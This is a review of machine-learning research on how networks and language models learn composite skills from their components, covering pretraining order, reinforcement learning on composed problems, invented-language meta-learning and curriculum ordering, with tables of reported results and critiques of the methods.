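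Kwon and colleagues did see the same order of learning in a version of GPT-2. They trained it on linear regression with ten inputs, mixed with a version in which only five of the inputs mattered. The network learned the five-input version first and the full version soon after.

They also point out that researchers use "task diversity" to mean either the number of functions of one kind, such as different lists of weights, or the number of different kinds. The number of functions affects whether a network memorises its training functions or learns a general method, while having more kinds shortens the plateau.

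### What the common step could be

One candidate for the common step is the *induction head*, a mechanism in transformers that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it. Kim and colleagues tested this with a retrieval task that requires the same operation. Each prompt lists keys with their values and then repeats one of the keys, and the network has to give its value. Networks that had first learned retrieval did not leave the plateau on the other tasks significantly sooner, so the common step must involve more than an induction head.

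Learning where to attend is a broader possibility. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. During the loss plateau, its attention gradually shifted towards the right positions. When they gave a new network the trained attention weights from the start, there was no significant plateau. The plateau remained when they instead gave it other trained parts, such as the layers that process the numbers after attention has collected them.

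*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in language models trained on ordinary text. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared suddenly, and at different times in runs that differed only in their starting parameters. The model from just before such a jump showed most of the improvement when given the attention patterns from just after it.

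Neither study tested whether mixing tasks helps a network learn where to attend. Attention also can't be the whole explanation, because mixing shortened the plateau in Mamba and Hyena too, which don't use attention. Kim and colleagues don't identify the common step.

They also found an exception. In the Regbench task, each prompt contains strings from a randomly generated machine with a limited number of internal states, and the network has to predict the next symbol. Training on Regbench and quadratic regression together shortened the plateau for quadratic regression but not for Regbench. Perhaps Regbench requires the common step and also a harder one that the network doesn't learn from quadratic regression.

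### Whether these tasks form a hierarchy

The six tasks don't form a hierarchy in the sense used so far. A weighted sum of ten numbers is not a step in the definition of a two-bit parity, yet training on one helps a network learn the other. Leaky ReLU regression comes closest to being a composite, because it applies one further operation to a weighted sum. But networks trained on a single task learned it faster than linear regression, so they didn't need to master linear regression first.

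The procedures the network learns may still share a part. If so, that part is a component with no examples of its own, like the XOR modules that evolved in Kashtan and colleagues' circuits without a reward of their own. Panigrahy and Zhang's claim covers only cases where the components have examples, but Kim and colleagues' results show that related tasks can make one another easier to learn without them.

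### A composite and its components in one prompt

In-context learning can also involve a real hierarchy. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on prompts that first give examples of two components and then examples of their composite. All three functions raise a number to a power and take the remainder after division by 59. The numbers a and b change from prompt to prompt, and the network has to work them out:

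| Part of the prompt | Function | Output for x = 3 if a = 2 and b = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First component | aˣ | 8 |
| Second component | bˣ | 39 |
| Composite | b to the power aˣ | 4 |

The last output is 4 because 6⁸ leaves a remainder of 4.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained other networks on the same kinds of examples, giving each function the same weight, but put only one function in each prompt. Both groups of networks therefore trained on the components as well as the composite, and differed only in how the examples were grouped into prompts. The test used pairs of a and b that had not occurred together in training.

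Both groups reached high accuracy, but the networks with grouped prompts made fewer errors on the composite, even on the first composite question, which they had to answer from the components alone. In a typical design, the other networks had already seen 20 examples of the composite itself.

The grouped networks also seemed to compute the composite in steps. When the networks were working on the composite, Lee and colleagues could read the value of the inner power from the grouped networks' internal activations much more easily than from the other networks'. Networks trained on prompts with ten examples of each component and four of the composite failed completely when the components in a prompt used different values of a and b from the composite.

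With four examples of each component and 16 of the composite, the networks relied less on the components. They learned to infer the composite from its own examples before they learned the components. Even with mismatched components, they improved slightly as they saw more examples of the composite.

The comparison networks also had the components in their training data, but they apparently learned to compute the composite another way. So interleaving a composite with its components doesn't guarantee that a network will build the composite from them. The experiment doesn't show whether the components made the composite faster to learn, because no network was trained on the composite alone.

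The components also help only if the network can identify them. When Lee and colleagues used remainders after division by 41, grouping helped only in the design with 11 examples of each component. With fewer examples, the networks couldn't reliably identify the components.

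## The order in which language models acquire skills

Language models get most of their abilities from *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This training is interleaved, because passages that involve spelling, translation, arithmetic and many other skills arrive in no particular order. If the small experiments are a guide, a language model should still learn simple skills before the skills that combine them. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis and add that different models should learn the skills in much the same order.

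### Ninety-one small tasks

The developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten such models, which have 410 million to 13 billion parameters. (They write that they used nine models, but their main comparison includes ten.) The checkpoints cover up to the first trillion tokens of training, but only the first 300 billion for the Pythia models.

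Each checkpoint attempted 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks, which chain simple ones together. The prompts contained worked examples, and only an exact match counted as correct:

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a verb into its gerund | run | running |
| Capitalise | b | B |
| Turn a verb into its gerund, then capitalise it | run | RUNNING |
| Translate from Spanish to English, then reverse the letters | hola | olleh |

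In the third task, the model has to turn "run" into "RUNNING" without writing down the intermediate word, "running". Liu and colleagues say a task has emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy on it passes 80%.

The models learned to copy a string first. They next learned other simple operations on strings and how to answer questions about a short passage, then logic and facts such as capital cities, and finally arithmetic with several steps. Liu and colleagues compared models using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, two models of the same size trained on very different mixtures of ordinary text and code.

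Composites usually came after their components, but not always:

| When the composite emerged | Cases |
|---|---|
| No earlier than any of its components | 54 |
| Earlier than one component | 19 |
| Earlier than both components | 3 |

It isn't clear what these 76 cases are. They could be pairs of a composite task and one of its components, since 76 is twice the number of composite tasks, but a single pair can't show that a composite came before *both* components. Counting every composite in every model would give 380 cases. The 71% success rate is therefore only a rough guide.

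Tasks that a model never learned also affect the count. Liu and colleagues place them together at the end of the order, so a composite that never emerges counts as coming no earlier than its components. Twelve of the 38 composites end by reversing the letters, and accuracy on these was usually zero throughout training. Unless Liu and colleagues left them out, many of the 54 cases may be composites that the models failed to learn.

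The exceptions also have a likely explanation. All three composites that models learned before both of their components involve giving a first letter. One is to reverse a word and give the first letter of the result, but a model can do that without reversing anything, by giving the word's last letter. The simple first-letter task may also have been harder in the form tested, because its example uses a whole sentence while the composites use single words. Liu and colleagues stress that their hierarchy describes how they built the tasks, which may differ from how a model solves them.

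### How far the models agree

The agreement between models depends on how emergence is defined. Instead of a fixed threshold, Liu and colleagues also tried a relative one, such as 80% of the best accuracy that the model ever reaches on the task:

| Definition of emergence | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
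| 50% of the model's best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 |

They point out that a relative threshold can be misleading for weak models. A model that never gets more than 10% of answers right passes the 80% relative threshold when it reaches 8%, even though it has hardly learned the task.

This is a reasonable defence, but fixed thresholds have the opposite problem. All unlearned tasks tie for last place, so two models that fail at the same tasks will appear to learn tasks in similar orders. If two models failed at the same third of the tasks and learned the rest in unrelated orders, their correlation would still be about 0.69. If they failed at the same half, it would be about 0.86. So some of the correlation between models may come from which tasks they can learn at all, rather than the order in which they learn them.

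### Predicting one task from others

Liu and colleagues also represented each task as a list of numbers by averaging a model's internal activations over prompts that it answered correctly. They then predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change during training, using only the accuracy curves for other tasks and giving more weight to tasks with similar representations.

When the other tasks included composites, the predictions were off by about 11 percentage points on average. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks, the average error rose to 24 points. Knowing when a model learned the components was therefore not enough to predict well when it would learn the composite. (The first test is fairly easy, since translating French and then capitalising is very similar to translating French and then switching to lower case.)

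### Why the order doesn't show a cause

Harder tasks take longer to learn whether or not they build on easier ones. So even if models always learned composite skills after their components, this would not show that learning the components helped them learn the composites, which the claim about hierarchies requires.

A fixed threshold can produce this order by itself. If a model gets the gerund right 85% of the time and the capitals right 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, both components would count as having emerged before the composite did. The composite passes 80% only when accuracy on each component reaches about 89%. This follows from multiplying probabilities, so it would hold even if practice with gerunds did nothing to speed up learning how to combine them with capitals.

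The opposite order wouldn't refute the claim either. In Minniti and colleagues' experiments, small networks often learned composites before their components when the composites were much more common in the data.

To find out whether a component helps a model learn a composite skill, we would have to change the training data. We could train one model on text without examples of the component, and another on text with the same amount of unrelated material removed. Both would get the same examples of the composite. If the first model learned the composite later, the component must have helped. This is very hard with ordinary text, because almost every page involves skills such as forming gerunds, so it is easier to add examples of a component than to remove them.

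### Measuring which skills help which

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure such effects in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*. They say that skill A helps skill B if a model needs no more data in total to learn B from an even mixture of A and B than from B alone. This test is strict because the examples of A count toward the total. In practice, they trained for a fixed number of steps both ways and compared the resulting losses on B.

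One of Chen and colleagues' tasks is a chain of reasoning in which each variable after the first depends on the one before it. Given "b = not y, r = 1, y = not r", the model has to work out that r is 1, so y is 0, so b is 1. Finding the value of the first variable in the chain is one skill, finding the second is another, and so on. Chen and colleagues took a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters and trained it on these puzzles. The model reached the target loss on the third skill in 35.9% fewer steps when it trained on an even mixture of the first three skills than when it trained on the third alone. Only a third of the examples in the mixture were of the third skill, so the model needed about a fifth as many of them as it did without the other two skills.

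This supports the claim, though the benefit is much smaller than in Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment, where no network learned the composite task when trained on it alone. Here the model could learn the third skill on its own.

In their test, training on one skill also helped the model learn another that does not depend on it. When adding three-digit numbers, the model learned to give the last digit of the sum in 32% fewer steps when half of the examples asked for the middle digit. If anything, the middle digit depends on the last, because it may need a carry from the last column, so training on the composite skill helped the model learn its component.

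In an experiment with more realistic data, a model was trained on a mixture of question writing and question answering in both English and Spanish. Its loss on writing questions about Spanish texts was 4.1% lower than when it was trained on that task alone, even though the mixture included only a quarter as many examples of the task. Spanish question writing plausibly combines knowing Spanish with knowing how to write questions, but the improvement could equally be the benefit that Baxter described for tasks that only share a representation.

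Chen and colleagues also checked every pair of skills in three collections of text:

| Collection | What they treated as a skill | Share of possible links where one skill helped another |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions with answers) | Type of instruction | 97.4% |
| Natural Instructions (many language tasks) | Category of task | 42.7% |
| Pile of Law (legal texts) | Source of the text | 3.9% |

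Only the middle row looks like a hierarchy. In Alpaca, almost every skill helped every other skill, which we would also see if someone divided the data at random. In the legal texts, almost no skill helped another. Whether a collection contains useful components therefore depends on the data and on how we divide it into skills.

Chen and colleagues used these measurements to choose training mixtures. Their method, Skill-it, gives more weight to skills with a high loss and to the skills that help them, and adjusts the mixture during training. On the reasoning chains, it raised the saving in training steps only from 35.9% to 38.1%, so most of the saving came from including the components. On addition, it raised the saving from 32% to 59%.

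### Adding logic before language

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used Liu and colleagues' tasks to test the effect of added data. They first trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.6 billion tokens of formal logic. Each example gave premises and a goal, and the model had to write the next step of the proof. They then discarded the parts of the network tied to logical symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text.

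For comparison, they trained one model on the text alone and two others that began with different artificial data. These were the average accuracies on 17 of the tasks at the end of training:

| Training before ordinary text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Formal logic | 87.4% |
| Matching nested brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting lists and combining sets | 76.8% |

The model that began with logic reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model that began without it. Even counting the logic data, it needed about 33 billion fewer tokens. The model that began with sorting and sets got about as much extra data but didn't improve, so the benefit must have come from something specific to logic.

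The size of the effect is uncertain, because Cheng and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. The model without extra data must have passed 80% at some point for the comparison to be possible, but it finished at 77.3%, so accuracy can fall by several points during training. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one model with extra data reached 80%, which excludes any task that only the model without extra data learned. Some tasks have very few test questions, and one has a single question.

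Logical proofs aren't components of tasks such as forming a plural, so this experiment doesn't test the claim about hierarchies directly. The result is closer to Kim and colleagues' finding that tasks with no obvious connection can share a step. The experiment does show that added data can change when skills emerge while leaving their order fairly similar. The correlations between the orders in the four models ranged from 0.56 to 0.90.

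*AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) compares training on a rule's components with training that includes an unrelated rule, though it does not study language models. A program has to discover a rule for putting objects into buckets. One such rule combines two simpler ones, which specify the bucket for each kind of object and the order in which to use the buckets. The program learned the combined rule much faster after training on both components, and training on only one helped less. Training on one component and an unrelated rule often gave widely varying results.

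Examples of simple tasks can also lower a model's accuracy on a composite task when they appear in the prompt instead of the training data. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this effect in open models, which often failed to recognise which skills to use and how to put them together. Performance improved when the researchers matched each example to the step of the composite task that it illustrated.

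### Narrow models and broad data

If components matter in ordinary pretraining, a model meant for one job may need to learn from much more than examples of that job. This possibility motivated Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment. They observe that the best system in any particular field today is usually a general one, and that specialised models are mostly general models with some further training. We would expect this if components matter, but it could also be because companies put far more money and computation into general models.

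They also compared ways of making small, specialised networks, both for recognising handwritten digits and for language. They tentatively found that removing parts of a broad network works better than training a narrow one from scratch. A network made this way inherits all the broad network's training, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of broad data from the value of more training. The original mixture of training data may also affect how easy it is to separate out one skill. According to *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), transformers trained on an even mixture of two tasks handled both through a shared pathway, while those that began training mostly on one task developed separate circuits.

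But narrow training clearly works in some fields, such as self-driving cars, which Michaud and colleagues give as an example. Chen and colleagues' results on legal texts are more relevant to language models. Training on one source of text helped with almost none of the others, so a model learned each source best by training on it alone.

However, Chen and colleagues' experiments start with models already trained on general text. These models have learned English, the component that legal texts are most likely to share, before they are trained on any court rulings. A fairer test would be to train two models from scratch on the same legal texts, and train one of them on general text as well.

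## Performing combinations never seen in training

Suppose one function reverses a word and another doubles every letter. Reversing "cat" and then doubling gives "ttaacc". Most of the experiments so far tested whether practice with the two functions makes the combination easier to learn from examples of that combination. A test of compositional generalisation checks whether the learner answers "ttaacc" without having seen any such examples.

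A network that learns a combination faster from its own examples may still fail on combinations it never saw in training. In Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment, every training example had either one control bit on or all four. A network could get all of these right and still give wrong answers when two control bits are on, because the training examples don't specify the correct answer in that case.

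### When the training facts settle the answer

A learner may fail on a new combination because its training data don't determine the right answer. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) works out when this happens for a simple kind of network that gives each item a position and each relation a displacement. To learn that relation x leads from A to B, the network adjusts these numbers until A + x = B.

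Suppose x means "two floors up", y means "three floors up" and z means "five floors up", but the network sees only the letters. It learns that x leads from A to B and y leads from B to C. Whether it can work out that z leads from A to C depends on what else it has seen of z:

| Training facts | What they imply about z |
|---|---|
| A + x = B, B + y = C, D + z = E | Nothing |
| A + x = B, B + y = C, A + z = C | z = x + y |

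In the first row, the network has examples of all three relations, but z could be 5, 4 or anything else as long as E changes to match. In the second row, the first two equations give A + x + y = C, so z must equal x + y. Then, if x leads from F to G and y leads from G to H, the network can infer that z leads from F to H, even though no training fact connects F and H directly.

Rydel proves that the training facts determine a law such as z = x + y if and only if we can derive its equation by adding and subtracting multiples of the training equations. If we can't, more training on the same facts won't determine the law, though the network may still get the right answer by luck.

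Even when the facts determine a law, the network takes time to learn it. Rydel splits what the network has to learn into independent parts, each with a number λ that measures how strongly the facts constrain it. These numbers are the "spectrum" of the title. In a one-layer network, the error in each part shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt/τ), where t is the training time and τ is a constant. The error shrinks ten times as fast if λ is ten times larger, and never shrinks if λ is zero.

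Rydel tested the theory on 200 artificial worlds. In one experiment, networks learned 16 laws backed by different amounts of evidence. The median time to master a law ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes through the data for networks with one layer, but only from 1,125 to 1,400 for networks with three. The theory predicted nearly all the individual times to within 25 passes.

Two other experiments measured the effect of adding a single linking fact. In the first, the fact settled what z meant, like A + z = C above. In the second, it joined two structures that the networks had learned separately:

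| Test | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen uses of z, with the linking fact | 77.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Unseen uses of z, without it | 10.9% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Questions across the two structures, with the linking fact | 77.8 of 80 | 79.9 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Questions across the two structures, without it | 0.7 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Joining the structures also caused some forgetting. In 468 of the 600 runs, the network lost at least one fact it had already learned, but it recovered all the lost facts in every run except one.

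One fact is enough here partly because these networks can represent a relation only as a displacement, so relations can combine only by addition. A more flexible network could fit the same facts in many more ways, and would probably need more evidence to rule out the wrong ones. Rydel's networks are also linear, and the experiments don't show whether the predictions hold for nonlinear ones.

### Rules that never appeared together

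Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, tested a nonlinear network on puzzles similar to Sudoku. Every row and column of a 6 × 6 grid must contain the numbers 1 to 6, and each world adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. One rule forbids repeats on a diagonal, for example, and another requires each number in the last row to be 3 more than the one in the first row, wrapping round after 6. The network gets a symbolic description of the extra rules, two solved puzzles that follow them, or no information about them. These are the percentages of puzzles that it solved completely:

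| What is new in the test | No information | Description | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| Rules from two groups that never mixed in training | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule with some parts that never occurred together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| A rule whose parts had all occurred together in pairs | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |

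The "parts" of a rule are its type, whether it applies to rows or columns, which ones, and the number to add.

The network had almost no trouble with new combinations when the rules had been mixed freely in training. But when rules from the two groups had never appeared in the same world, a description was hardly better than no information, even though the network had practised every rule. Accuracy rose as Gangloff and Hůla added training worlds that mixed the groups, and descriptions became more useful than solved puzzles once about a fifth of the training worlds were mixed.

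In the fourth row, the description did more harm than good. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a network that always gets a correct description never has to learn to work out the rules from the grid. When they hid the description in half of the training examples, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 58.8%.

### Reinforcement learning on composed problems

Language models may need less evidence about how functions combine, because ordinary text and code contain many nested functions. Several groups have tested this with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Unlike in the experiments with labelled steps, the model isn't given the correct intermediate steps.

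Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model with 8 billion parameters 25 functions on strings, with meaningless names such as "func_16". They then trained it further on some of these functions, and tested it on combinations of the others:

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
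| Imitating its own correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model also solved about 15% of problems with four functions. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-Training Induce Skill Composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with handling longer problems. The two-function problems here test only new combinations, while problems with more functions also test the ability to handle greater length.

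Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. On three-function problems, the other versions of the model ignored the composition in more than half of their responses, for instance by working out only one function. Reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated this mistake, and most of the remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong. Liu and colleagues saw a similar mistake in their experiments with prompts. As they added examples of one simple task, models became more likely to perform only that task when asked for the composite.

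Yuan and colleagues argue that the model learned a new skill rather than just becoming more likely to give answers it could already find. On five-function problems, its lead over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt per problem to about 25 with a thousand. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for chains of symbol rewrites, where a model trained with reinforcement learning solved problems the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

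The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on pairs of string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. But a model that hadn't first learned the basic skills of Countdown failed completely.

Other experiments also found that practising the components alone isn't enough. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of operations. Practice on single operations helped little with sequences, but practice on sequences generally helped with single operations too. Both kinds of training had the same number of steps, but each sequence contained several operations, so some of the advantage may come from extra practice.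 Extra practice can't explain the result on the hardest task, which involves combining the results of separate branches. The models were already nearly perfect at that task's single operations, yet practising them left accuracy on long combinations near zero.

The pattern extends to mathematics problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems with checkable answers into pairs and trained models on the pairs with reinforcement learning. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%.

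### Whether two-part examples must come first

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a stricter requirement. Their problems used arithmetic that wraps around at 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. They first trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to ordinary problems. One version also saw two-part problems, in which the second part uses the answer to the first. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts.

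The version that had seen two-part problems improved substantially. The other version didn't improve at all, although it had learned the skills each part needed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition to longer chains but doesn't teach it from scratch, and they note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues' model got its two-part problems during reinforcement learning, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model got them beforehand. No model in either experiment learned to handle longer chains without training on two-part problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning on two-part problems with the second version, which would have been closer to Yuan and colleagues' test. Model size may also matter.

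Reinforcement learning also helped more when the training problems were harder. In another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a model that had learned two solution methods from problems with two to five steps solved 47% of problems with six to nine steps. Reinforcement learning on the shorter problems raised this to 60%, and on the longer ones to 95.7%. Much of the gain came from learning which method to use for each problem.

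### When checking the final answer is enough

A model that gets only a verdict on its final answer has to discover which intermediate steps were right. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a simplified model that already has all the components and has to choose one at each step. For each possible choice, they define a *task-advantage ratio*:

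(chance of a correct final answer with this choice) / (chance without it)

Training makes a choice more likely, on average, if its ratio is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose that at every step the right choice has a ratio of at least 1 + α and all wrong choices have ratios below 1, and that this remains true during training. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the model then learns a chain of S steps in a number of updates on the order of

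(1 + 1/α) × S² × log(S/m) / m²

where m is the smaller of the error we allow and the lowest starting probability of a right choice. If α stays the same, doubling the length of the chain therefore takes slightly more than four times as many updates.

For example, if every wrong step halves the chance of a correct final answer, the right choice has a ratio of 2 at each step, so α is 1 however long the chain is. In parity, if the model decides one by one whether to include each of 16 bits, a right decision helps only if the other 15 are also right. If the model starts by guessing, α is 1/2¹⁵, or about 0.00003. Each additional bit halves α, so the number of updates grows exponentially with the number of bits.

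Even with partial credit, long chains can take many attempts to learn. The theorem counts only updates, and it assumes that the model retries each problem until it gets a correct answer. If the model starts with an even chance of making the right choice at each step, and each wrong step halves the chance of success, it solves a 50-step problem only about once in 1.8 million attempts. This may be why two-part problems mattered so much for Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model. Without them, it may have solved too few of the longer problems to learn from its successes.

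The starting model can also determine which solution training finds. In one of Barzilai and colleagues' examples, the prompt is 1 or 2, equally often, and the model has to write two digits. The checker always accepts 1 1, but it accepts 2 2 only when the prompt is 1. If the model writes 1 with probability p for each digit, starting with 1 succeeds with probability p, and starting with 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. These are equal at p = 1/3. If p starts above 1/3, the model learns to write 1 1 and is always right. If p starts below 1/3, it learns to write 2 2 and is right only half the time.

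### Practice on invented languages

Another approach is to give a network general practice in combining things. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks that learn by association can't guarantee systematic combination, which they considered essential to thought. Lake and Baroni replied in 2023 with *meta-learning for compositionality*. They trained a network on many small invented languages, each with its own words and rules. For each language, the network saw a few examples and had to interpret new phrases without further training. If "tuf" means red, "mip" means blue and "tuf blick" means red red, then "mip blick" should mean blue blue.

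Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) repeated this training in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. Their transformer interpreted 95.2% of new phrases correctly in 200 test languages. But 178 of those languages used a combination of rule forms that had occurred in training, and only one contained a new form. The test therefore mostly measured whether the network could put new words into familiar structures.

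They then changed the structures. Accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word phrases to 64.5% on eight-word phrases, the longest in training, and to 16.3% on nine-word phrases. Lake and Baroni had said they expected success only on languages like those in training, so the failure on nine-word phrases isn't surprising. The decline at lengths seen in training is harder to explain this way.

The most direct test used two rules, one that swaps the phrases on either side of a word and one that keeps them in order. The examples showed both rules and the two ways of combining a pair of them:

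| Phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swap, swap, swap | 100% |
| Both parts of "swap, keep, swap", asked separately | 98.8% |
| "Swap, keep, swap" as a whole | 0% |

In most cases, the network responded to the last kind of phrase as if it were "swap, swap, swap". A network that Lake and Baroni had released showed the same pattern.

Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network fits new words into structures from its training and doesn't learn the rules themselves. They think adding this kind of phrase to the training would only give it one more structure. That is plausible but untested. About three quarters of the training phrases used at most one rule, so the network had little training on long combinations. Nobody knows how well people would do on the same phrases, and other network designs might do better.

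### How much of each to include

Together, these results imply that training data need examples of every component and some short composites, but not of the particular combination we want. In a visual experiment that Willkomm and colleagues cite, removing the two-step examples from training cut accuracy on three-step problems from 87% to 21%.

Which components must appear in composites during training depends on how the model works. Gangloff and Hůla's network fills in the grid without writing out its reasoning, and it needed to see rules from the two groups together. Yuan and colleagues' model could combine functions it had practised only separately, as long as it had practised combining others. It writes out each intermediate string, so it can use the same procedure whatever the functions are. But a model may still need to practise a component in composites if it learns that component late.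 In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning could restore skills missing from earlier training only through practice on composites that used them, not on the skills alone.

There is no general figure for how much of the training data must be composites. A single linking fact was enough for Rydel's networks, and Gangloff and Hůla's network did well once about a fifth of its training worlds mixed the two groups. Almost a quarter of the phrases in the invented languages used two or more rules, yet the transformer failed on "swap, keep, swap". The variety of the composites therefore matters as well as their number.

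A model needs less of this training if an ordinary program does some of the combining. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a language model to write code that splits a long document into pieces, passes each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers. After training only on short tasks, the system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times longer. The same model without the program improved less. Each copy still received only short inputs of a familiar kind, however long the task was.

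## Whether the order of examples matters

If the training data contain both a composite and its components, a teacher can shuffle the examples or put the components first. Shuffling is simpler because the teacher doesn't have to know which functions are components. School courses and animal training usually go from simple to complex, though, and in some experiments a chosen order works better than a shuffled one.

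### Losing a part while learning the whole

The main reason to interleave tasks is to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the model learned from an old one. This forgetting can happen even when the old task is a component of the new one.

Take a network with two adjustable numbers, u and v. The part is doubling, for which the network outputs u × x, so it needs u = 2. The whole is doubling and then tripling, for which it outputs u × v × x, so it needs uv = 6. Suppose the network learns the part first, while v stays at 1, and then trains on the whole alone. Its outputs are too small, and raising either number would help, so gradient descent raises both:

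| Training | u | v | 10 doubled | 10 doubled, then tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The part | 2 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| The part, then only the whole | 2.77 | 2.16 | 27.7 | 60 |
| Both, interleaved | 2 | 3 | 20 | 60 |

After the second stage, the network computes the whole function perfectly but can no longer double. Many pairs of numbers multiply to 6, and examples of the whole function fit all of them equally well. Interleaving examples of doubling favours the pair that includes 2.

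Losing the component function doesn't matter to someone who wants only the composite function. But if the next function were "double, then add 1", the network would have to learn doubling again. With a harder composite, the network could also lose the component before making any use of it.

Regular practice of earlier tasks reduces forgetting. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer trained an image network on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a red object, adding one question each round. Half the examples were for the newest question and the rest for earlier ones. Adding the second question interfered strongly with the first, but by the last few rounds, new questions hardly affected the first. Davidson and Mozer also trained copies of the network on the newest question alone. These copies forgot the first question, but more slowly if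 the network had practised it in more rounds.

### Easy first, or all difficulties at once

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, found an early case in which an easy-to-hard order did badly. Their recurrent network read short Python programs one character at a time and had to output the number that each program would print. Programs were harder if they had longer numbers or more operations nested inside one another. The two researchers compared four ways of choosing examples:

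| Strategy | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Only programs of the target difficulty |
| Naive | The easiest programs first, then harder ones each time progress stops |
| Mixed | Programs of random difficulty, up to the target |
| Combined | Some chosen by the naive strategy and some by the mixed one |

The naive strategy was sometimes worse than the baseline, which had no easy programs. The combined strategy was best in every setting. In a second task, repeating a string of digits from memory, the combined strategy didn't always beat the mixed strategy, but both always beat the naive strategy and the baseline. So an easy-to-hard order helped in some cases, but only when the data included harder examples from the start.

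With the combined strategy, the network also learned to add nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy per digit, measured when it was given the correct earlier digits. If the errors were independent, about 90% of ten-digit answers would be entirely right.

Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that the naive order fails because of how the network uses its memory. A network trained only on five-digit numbers does best to spread those five digits over its whole memory. When training moves on to six-digit numbers, the network has to reorganise everything to make room. Including some long numbers from the start would prevent this. They consider the explanation plausible but didn't test it.

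### When the easy inputs are rare

Training on a mixture of easy and hard examples can produce a curriculum even if nobody orders them. This happens in the proof about transformers and chains of hops, but there the short chains had as much weight in the loss as the long ones. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) prove in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* that when easy examples are rare, training on them first can make learning faster.

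All the examples come from a single parity, and only the inputs vary in difficulty. In a *dense* input, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In a *sparse* input, nearly all the bits are 0. Sparse inputs are easier to learn from. In the light bulb example, if the bulb is off when every switch is off, then in a record with just one switch on, the bulb is on only if that switch matters.

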